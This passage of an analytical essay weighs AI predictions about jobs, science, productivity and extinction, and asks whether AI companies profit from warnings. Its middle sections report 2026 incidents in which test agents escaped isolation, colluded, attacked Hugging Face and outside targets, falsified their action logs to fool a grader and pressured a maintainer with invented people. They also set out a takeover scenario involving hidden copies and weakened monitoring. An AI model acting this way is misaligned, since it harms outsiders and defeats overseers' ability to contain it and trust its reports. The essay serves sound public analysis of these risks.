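He was partly right about the images. In a Swedish trial of breast screening with more than 100,000 women, radiologists who used AI found 29% more cancers and did 44% fewer readings. But Mousa (2025), in *AI isn't replacing radiologists*, cites a study of three hospitals in which reading images took up just over a third of radiologists' time. They also talk to patients and other doctors. And when scans become quicker to read, doctors may order more of them.

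Hinton's mistaken warning could have harmed patients. If medical schools and hospitals had followed his advice to stop training radiologists, patients would now face a serious shortage of them.

### Entry-level jobs

Amodei predicted in May 2025 that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) looked for early signs of such losses in records from ADP, the largest US provider of payroll software. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 16% relative to less exposed ones, after controlling for changes that affected each firm as a whole. Experienced workers saw no similar decline. The losses occurred mainly in occupations where AI replaces people's work instead of helping with it.

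*No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Smith, 2026) reports that the gap had widened to 19% by August 2026, but that the three economists still found no widespread displacement. The figure compares workers in occupations more and less exposed to AI, so hiring in the less exposed occupations can also widen the gap. It therefore doesn't mean that AI has destroyed 19% of young workers' jobs in the more exposed occupations.

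Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, used a government survey of US households to study unemployment from June to August 2026. They found no significant rise among recent graduates compared with older graduates or young people without degrees. The official rate leaves out some people who want a job. Including them added nearly two percentage points to graduates' unemployment, but they still found no significant increase.

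Both findings can be true. If a graduate can't get a programming job and works in a shop instead, employment in an exposed occupation is lower but unemployment doesn't rise. The household survey also covers far fewer young people than the payroll records, so it could miss a small rise in unemployment.

The gap grew by three percentage points in the nine months between the two versions of the payroll study. At that rate it would reach about 34% by May 2030, when Amodei's five-year period ends. Faster progress in AI could widen it more quickly. Amodei seems to have been right about which workers would be affected first, but so far the losses are far below half of all entry-level office jobs.

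### The attack on Hugging Face

Researchers predicted that AI systems would do things nobody had asked for. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that advanced AI would tend to acquire resources and protect itself unless its designers prevented this. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), which Amodei co-wrote, warned of *reward hacking*, in which a system earns a high score in a way its designers didn't intend. Neither paper said when these problems would appear, so the predictions can't be judged on timing.

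In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It had weakened their safeguards for the test and tried to isolate the agents from one another and from the internet. About 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and exchanged over 70,000 messages and files in less than a week, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). About 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face.

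The agents ran their own programs on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how some later gained full control of a group of the company's own research computers. The incident did not affect OpenAI's customer data or products.

Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not know its agents were attacking another company. One of its teams had noticed agents leaving messages for each other in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July didn't understand the significance of this. OpenAI's monitoring raised the alarm on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face announced the break-in.

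The agents were mainly trying to cheat. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other came from that group. The agents had already found a way to work out the answers. But they concluded that the automatic grader would also check how they had got them, and most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face were looking for clues about the grader. OpenAI's grader made no such check, so the attack did not improve their scores.

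Some agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside the task or unethical, but joined in anyway. Some also tried to falsify the records of their own actions. Wijk and colleagues found small falsifications in about 7% of the records they examined, and concluded that the agents were trying to deceive the grader, not people. The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and looked mostly at one week of events, so they can't rule out more serious tampering later.

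OpenAI found that cheating became more common during one of the training runs behind the main model, and that training then reinforced it. The company called the incident a "warning shot".

### The British test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, had a similar incident later that month. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 attempts at a hacking exercise by agents built on seven models. In 10 of these attempts, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Agents built on Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, and agents built on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

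In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project, then invented several people to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm, but said only human vigilance had prevented it in several cases.

The conditions of the test made this behaviour more likely. AISI gave the agents internet access and switched off safeguards that the public versions have. Some instructions mistakenly implied that the task had no legitimate solution, and nobody specifically told the agents to leave outsiders alone. But some agents misbehaved even when they had everything they needed to solve the task properly.

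The agents may not have recognised that their targets were real. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were part of the simulation. But it also attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly, though less often.

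Anthropic ran its own experiments, restarting the model from the middle or later stages of the attack. The model stopped on its own only 2% of the time, and 5% of the time in a separate test where researchers added evidence that the targets were real, according to Tech Times UK's *AI Showed No Mercy, Continuing Its Cyberattack* (2026). AISI cautioned that the model's reasoning might not have caused its behaviour but only justified a plan it was already following.

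Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions in nine of 43 attempts. That rate, about one in five, is high, but it comes from a hacking exercise with safeguards off, and the rate in ordinary use is unknown.

Heidy Khlaaf, a former safety engineer at OpenAI, blames the Hugging Face attack on the company's neglect of basic engineering. She is now at the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the AI industry. In the institute's *What really happened when OpenAI bots escaped a cybersecurity test*, she argues that talk of AI with intentions of its own lets OpenAI avoid responsibility while making its products look powerful. She is right that better isolation could have prevented the attack. But poor security explains how the agents got out, not why they tried. The predictions of 2008 and 2016 were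 about why agents would try, and they don't require software to have intentions in the human sense.

### What the incidents mean for predictions of extinction

Both incidents support the early steps in the argument for loss of control. Agents pursued aims that nobody had given them and harmed or tried to harm outsiders in the process. In OpenAI's case, they also evaded people's attempts to contain them. 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI* concludes that real events now bear out arguments that were once theoretical, though it acknowledges that the incidents caused no significant damage.

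The later steps remain untested. Breaking into servers is very different from disempowering humanity. The agents' aims came from a test, and there is no sign that any agent had plans for after it. OpenAI could still stop the agents once it found them.

Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators of the Hugging Face attack, wrote in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Cotra, 2026) that, compared with the simple cheating known six months earlier, the attack felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She expected that within another six months, agents would probably be able to keep copies of themselves running secretly inside an AI company. They could then recruit newer models, weaken the company's monitoring and gradually take control of its research. By then, governments and armies might depend on the company's systems.

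Cotra's alarm is worth taking seriously because she saw the evidence firsthand. But nobody can measure how close an AI takeover is, and her scenario requires several more failures in a row. She also fears that later agents will be better at hiding what they do, so people may not get another warning this clear.

How much the incidents should change someone's p(doom) depends on how surprising they were. If a person thought such an attack was twice as likely in a world heading for an existential catastrophe as in one that isn't, a p(doom) of 5% should rise to about 9.5%, and one of 0.1% to about 0.2%. Someone who had expected agents to behave this way in either world should hardly change their estimate.

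### Science and medicine

AI has produced its clearest benefits in mathematics, where it helped to solve two Millennium Prize problems in 2026. It has also made early progress in biology. In November OpenAI reported, in *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, that its general-purpose models had designed new proteins for five targets, and that some designs for each target showed signs of attaching to it in laboratory tests. About 11% of the designs attached to their targets, according to UA.News' *OpenAI says 11% of protein designs bound to targets* (2026). Many drugs work by attaching to a protein in the body, but a molecule that does so in a laboratory may still be unsafe or ineffective in a patient.

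Drugs that AI helped to discover have reached human trials. Jayatunga and colleagues (2024), in *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?*, counted 24 that had completed the first phase, which mainly tests safety. Of these, 21 succeeded, a much higher rate than the industry average. In the second phase, which tests whether a drug works, 4 of 10 succeeded, about the industry average. AI seemed to be better at designing safe molecules than at finding ones that would treat a disease, though ten drugs are too few to be sure.

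One of the most advanced AI-designed drugs is rentosertib, a treatment for a fatal lung disease. The company Insilico Medicine used AI to choose the protein it acts on and to design the molecule. In a 12-week trial of 71 patients, published in 2025, the amount of air patients could breathe out rose by an average of about 98 millilitres on the highest dose and fell by about 20 on a placebo. The trial was small and short, so larger ones have to confirm the benefit. By the end of 2025, regulators had not approved any drug designed by AI from the start.

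*AI in Science: Early Insights* (Codreanu and colleagues, 2026), a September study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, surveyed 637 scientists in the US and the UK, who reported that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. If they normally work 40 hours a week and spend the saved time on research, they could do about a fifth more. These savings are the scientists' own estimates, and Google, which sells AI, has an interest in the result. Amodei predicted a tenfold increase in the rate of discovery, though from much more capable AI.

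About 41% of the scientists said their backlog of untested ideas had grown, while 25% said it had shrunk. Codreanu and colleagues concluded that as AI makes some stages of research easier, the delays move to later stages such as testing. Sceptics of very fast medical progress had predicted this problem.

### Productivity

The economic gains are harder to detect. US output per hour grew by roughly 2% to 3% a year in 2024 and 2025, compared with about 1.5% a year between 2007 and 2019. AI may have contributed, but companies were also investing heavily and reorganising after the pandemic. Productivity grew at a similar rate during the internet boom around 2000, so these figures don't show the unprecedented growth that some AI executives predict.

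Studies of individual workers help explain why the national figures have moved so little. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers to official records. They found that workers who used chatbots saved about 3% of their time on average, with no significant effect on pay or hours. Their data ended in 2024, before companies began to use agents widely, so the effect today is probably larger.

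Predictions of growth above 10% a year are about AI far more capable than today's, so none of these figures can settle them.

### Why nobody can score predictions of extinction

Nobody would be left to record that a prediction of human extinction had come true, so any list of past extinction predictions contains only failures, however high the risk was. People could survive disempowerment, but they might disagree about whether it had happened or have no power to act on what they concluded.

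The absence of a catastrophe so far is also only weak evidence that AI is safe, because most of these predictions are about superintelligence, which doesn't exist yet. Someone who puts the risk of extinction from superintelligence at 50% and someone who puts it at 1% would both have expected humanity to survive until now.

Even a prediction of immediate danger would be hard to disprove. Suppose someone had claimed at the end of 2023 that AI had a 20% chance each year of causing human extinction. On that view, humanity still had a 51% chance of surviving the next three years, so its survival would count only slightly against the claim.

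People can at least check predictions about the steps that would come first. Cotra's six-month window ends around the end of February 2027, and Amodei's warning about a swarm of agents able to take over the internet runs until September. If neither danger appears, Cotra and Amodei may have been wrong, or the precautions they called for may have worked.

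## Do AI companies gain from predicting catastrophe?

AI companies can profit from warning about their own products, but the evidence suggests that most people who give these warnings believe them. Commercial pressure seems more often to lead companies to play down the danger and talk up the benefits.

### How a warning could make money

A warning that AI could overpower humanity implies that AI is extremely powerful, so investors may conclude that its makers have something valuable to sell. Warnings can also set a company apart from its rivals, since customers may prefer a supplier that seems careful and researchers may prefer to work for one. The State of AI, a newsletter, calls existential risk an "unusually cheap thing for Anthropic to discuss", because openness about danger is part of the company's brand.

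The other suspected motive is regulatory capture. Safety tests and legal advice cost roughly the same whatever a company's size. If complying with a new law cost $50 million a year, Anthropic would spend less than 0.1% of its revenue, which had reached an annual rate of about $65 billion in August 2026. A start-up with annual revenue of $100 million would spend half. If the start-up closed, Anthropic could take its customers.

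David Sacks, formerly President Trump's chief adviser on AI, makes this charge most often. He had been calling Anthropic's strategy "regulatory capture" well before December, when VandeHei and Allen reported his attack on Amodei's proposed law. In September he told the labs to slow down if they were worried and to stop asking for anything in return (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). He would rather rely on product liability, which lets people sue the makers of harmful products, than have officials approve models in advance.

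Critics on the left share part of this suspicion. Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, calls Trump a fool for rejecting regulation but doesn't want Anthropic and OpenAI to design it.

The accusers can have interests too. Sacks is a venture capitalist, and strict rules could hurt the kind of start-ups that venture capitalists fund. Some accusations also conflict with each other. The investor Gavin Baker complained on a podcast Sacks co-hosts that Amodei was turning the public against AI, which made data centres harder to build. If so, the warnings are bad marketing for the industry, though they could still help Anthropic at its rivals' expense.

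By contrast, the computer scientist Cal Newport argues in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay* that the companies are acting against their market interest. He thinks they could stop developing the most dangerous kinds of agents and lose almost no expected revenue, and guesses that they continue because their leaders believe superintelligence will either save the world or destroy it. On this view, the warnings are sincere but rest on beliefs closer to religion than to science.

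These explanations predict different behaviour:

| Explanation | What we would expect to see |
|---|---|
| Marketing | Companies with the most AI to sell warn the loudest, especially when they need money, and their staff are calm in private |
| Shutting out rivals | Big companies support rules that burden small competitors |
| Sincere belief | The warnings began before the products, outsiders agree with them, and some believers give up money |

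### Coxon and Hubinger

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote on X that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". He accused Anthropic and OpenAI, his previous employer, of gambling with people's lives. According to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, he argued that their safety work couldn't withstand the pressure to compete, without calling it fake. He also argued that private companies shouldn't be making such decisions alone.

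Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed. He put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10% and said the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) also quotes their colleague Samuel Marks, who wrote that more senior employees are generally more concerned.

Coxon's post drew more than 110 million views within days. Many people saw Hubinger's reply as either a terrible blunder or "a calculated dose of fear marketing", according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*. Anthropic was weeks away from filing for a share sale that could value it at $2 trillion.

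Coxon is hard to accuse of marketing. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that he left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares would have vested. Giving up that much money is strong evidence that he meant what he wrote. He still has a stake in OpenAI, but he attacked OpenAI too.

Hubinger and Marks still work for Anthropic, so they have not made the same sacrifice. But a company that markets itself on safety gains little when its head of alignment science admits that it has no plan for the hardest part of the job. Companies about to sell shares usually want their staff to say as little as possible. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026), a satire, describes an imaginary prospectus warning investors that employees were free to "scare the hell out of everyone on a random Tuesday".

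The posts drew reactions that a marketing department would not want. Fortune (2026) reported that Senator Bernie Sanders took the warnings at face value and promised a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. Gary Marcus called for a boycott of both companies' consumer products. The posts could still have been a publicity scheme that went wrong, but they are much easier to explain if the people who wrote them were frightened and didn't consult the publicity team.

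### What Anthropic told investors

On 26 October Anthropic filed the document a company needs before it can sell shares to the US public. In it, Anthropic warned that advanced AI without proper safeguards could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, counted risk factors on 93 of its 335 pages. SpaceX, Elon Musk's company and a rival in AI, had used 38 of more than 250 pages for risk factors in its own filing.

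Such a filing is meant to give investors the facts they need before they buy. If it leaves out something important and the shares fall, buyers can sue. Lawyers therefore tend to list everything that might go wrong, because adding a warning does little harm compared with the possible cost of omitting one. Regulators don't vouch for the contents, as the cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) makes clear.

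The sentence about existential risk in Anthropic's prospectus is almost no evidence of what the company's leaders believe. The State of AI argues that legal liability makes a prospectus more serious than a blog post, which is true of statements about what the company itself thinks. But this sentence begins "Concerns have been raised", according to ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026), and attributes the concerns to people inside and outside the company. It would be true even if every manager at Anthropic privately thought the danger was nonsense. Leaving the subject out after Amodei's public warnings would also have invited a lawsuit, so the company would have included the sentence whether or not its leaders believed the warnings.

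The page count isn't much more informative. Many of the 93 pages cover ordinary problems, such as keeping key staff, getting enough computing power and relying on a few large customers. Musk's estimate of the chance that AI destroys humanity is similar to Amodei's, but his company used far fewer pages.

The filing's restraint is also weak evidence that Anthropic's leaders don't believe their own warnings, because lawyers and bankers would have pushed for a restrained tone whatever the founders thought. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) complains that the filing mentions existential risk only briefly and impersonally. He thinks Anthropic played down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety because it wanted to sound like a normal company.

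Some of the more specific admissions are more useful because they are about the technology and its costs, and outsiders can check some of them. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that Anthropic's models have become better at getting round some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, which may make it harder for Anthropic to measure how well aligned they are. The company also warned that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic accident.

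A risk of extinction may worry investors less than it should. If AI kills everyone, Anthropic's shares will be worthless, but so will every other investment. Investors have more financial reason to worry about a smaller disaster that leads governments to restrict AI, because Anthropic's shares would then fall while other companies carried on.

### Would the proposed rules shut out rivals?

The best way to test the accusation of regulatory capture is to look at which companies the proposed rules would burden. Amodei says Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow down leading AI companies and give smaller competitors an advantage. Kahn (2026) reports in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* that many of the rules Anthropic has supported exempt companies with low revenue or training spending, or apply only to the most advanced models.

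Such exemptions would address much of Sacks's argument about small custom models if they survive in the final law. They would be less help to a company growing fast enough to challenge the leaders, because it would face the full cost of compliance just as it began to compete. Rules can still be worth having even if they favour big companies. Kahn accepts that large firms usually find compliance easier but points out that San Francisco has food-safety rules and still has more than 3,000 restaurants.

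Altman's ideas are more open to the charge. In July 2026 he proposed a US-led international body that would certify countries and companies, and use access to markets and leading models to make them comply. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) notes that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers and security teams to meet such requirements, while start-ups and developers of freely downloadable models would struggle.

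Anthropic has asked for some measures that would clearly help its business. Willison (2026) quotes its call for a crackdown on "industrial-scale distillation", in which developers train a cheaper model on a better model's answers. Stopping this might keep dangerous abilities from spreading, and would also protect Anthropic from cheap imitators. The company denies ever seeking a ban on freely downloadable models.

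The industry's record on legislation fits the capture theory badly. In 2024 California's legislature passed Senate Bill 1047, which would have imposed safety duties on developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have spared almost every start-up, and Google, OpenAI and Meta all opposed it. Anthropic first asked for changes that weakened the bill, then said its benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. The governor vetoed it. In May 2026 technology billionaires persuaded Trump to back away from an executive order on AI (Kahn 2026, *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*).

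Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) studied how large AI companies influence governments, a problem the researchers consider an emergency. The arguments they found most often were that regulation stifles innovation, creates red tape and harms the national interest. Companies that want favourable treatment seem to ask for fewer rules much more often than for rules to prevent human extinction.

Anthropic spent $1.97 million on federal lobbying in the second quarter of 2026 and OpenAI spent $1.2 million, a record for each company, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (2026). Older technology companies spend more. In the third quarter of 2025, Meta spent $5.8 million, Amazon $4.4 million and Google $3.6 million (Axios' *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025)). These figures don't show what the companies asked for, and the older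 companies also lobby on taxes, privacy and much else.

Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) reports that Anthropic's lobbyists worked on safety standards, export controls and cybersecurity. Export controls on chips could slow dangerous development in China, but they also hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors. When a policy both addresses a company's fears and helps its profits, the company's support for it can't show which matters more.

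### Warnings from people with less to gain

The fear of losing control of AI is much older than the AI companies. Musk and Altman were both warning about advanced AI by February 2015, when neither had an AI company to promote. This is good evidence that they didn't invent the danger to sell a product. The evidence is imperfect in Altman's case, because he helped found OpenAI later that year, and the danger was part of its appeal to donors and researchers.

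Outsiders give similar warnings. Bengio and Russell are university professors, and Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the risks. They may gain attention or research funding, but their income doesn't depend on Anthropic's share price. The typical researcher in the AI Impacts survey gave a lower estimate than Amodei or Hubinger, but one far from zero. Insiders may be more worried because they see the newest models, or because worried people are more likely to join companies like Anthropic.

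In July 2026, soon after the attack on Hugging Face, employees of competing AI companies published a joint letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that AI could advance "beyond our ability to understand or control" it once it automates AI research, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of AI development. The letter listed 1,171 signatories, and Willison later counted 1,324.

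The word "employees" is a little misleading, since the signers include Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division, all of whom have a great deal of money at stake. A cynic could also argue that slowing every company equally would keep the leaders in front. But that would leave behind Thinking Machines, a much smaller company whose chief scientist, John Schulman, also signed.

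A bigger weakness of the letter as evidence is that signing it required almost no sacrifice. It contains no mention of extinction and no request that any company slow down. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, said they didn't want a pause (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The letter shows that concern extends well beyond one company's publicity department, but it can't show how worried the typical employee is.

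Many leaders of the largest technology companies have dismissed fears of AI catastrophe, though they should be spreading them if fear sold AI. Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, called the idea of an AI overlord "overhyped" in 2018, and Huang and Zuckerberg have both criticised talk of doom. Their denials deserve the same suspicion as Anthropic's warnings, because Nvidia would sell fewer chips if AI development slowed, and Meta has released many models for anyone to download, which strict safety rules might prevent.

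In February 2026, Trump said he had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, after the company refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The dispute has continued in the courts and may put off other customers, as Nolan notes. This is evidence that Anthropic will sometimes put its principles before revenue, but the dispute wasn't about human extinction.

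### Softer warnings and bigger promises

Altman's statements became less alarming as OpenAI grew. Ten months after his "lights out" remark of January 2023, he said he didn't think humanity would go extinct. In a September 2024 essay, the only downside he specified was disruption to the labour market. Amodei's most hopeful essay came out the following month, partly in response to his reputation as a pessimist.

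This is the opposite of what the marketing theory predicts, because both companies were raising enormous sums at the time. Investors and customers may have made the companies' leaders more careful about frightening people. The leaders may also have become less worried, because ChatGPT mostly did what its users asked. Their warnings became stronger again in 2026, after agents attacked Hugging Face and AI began to speed up its own development. The timing is consistent with a response to these events, but also with marketing, since Anthropic was preparing to sell shares.

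Coxon claims that executives choose their words in the press "to sound sensible" while expressing fear in private. If he and Marks are right, public statements understate how afraid the companies' leaders are. But outsiders can't check what people say in private, and both men were already worried about AI.

AI companies gain more directly from hopeful predictions. Investors have a reason to buy shares if they expect AI to transform the economy, but not if they expect it to end the world. ABC News reports that the introduction to Anthropic's filing describes faster growth and cures for major diseases, and that the company expects AI to change the economy more than electricity or the internet did. According to Mowshowitz, the filing also says that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless its models can help build their successors, a process that Amodei wants governments to slow.

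Hopes and warnings both depend on claims about how powerful AI will soon become, which companies have a clear motive to exaggerate. Predictions that superintelligence will arrive soon therefore deserve more suspicion than an executive's admission that it might be dangerous. Amodei concedes part of this, writing in August that the most accurate criticism of AI companies, including his own, was that they had not yet delivered on their big promises to benefit the world.
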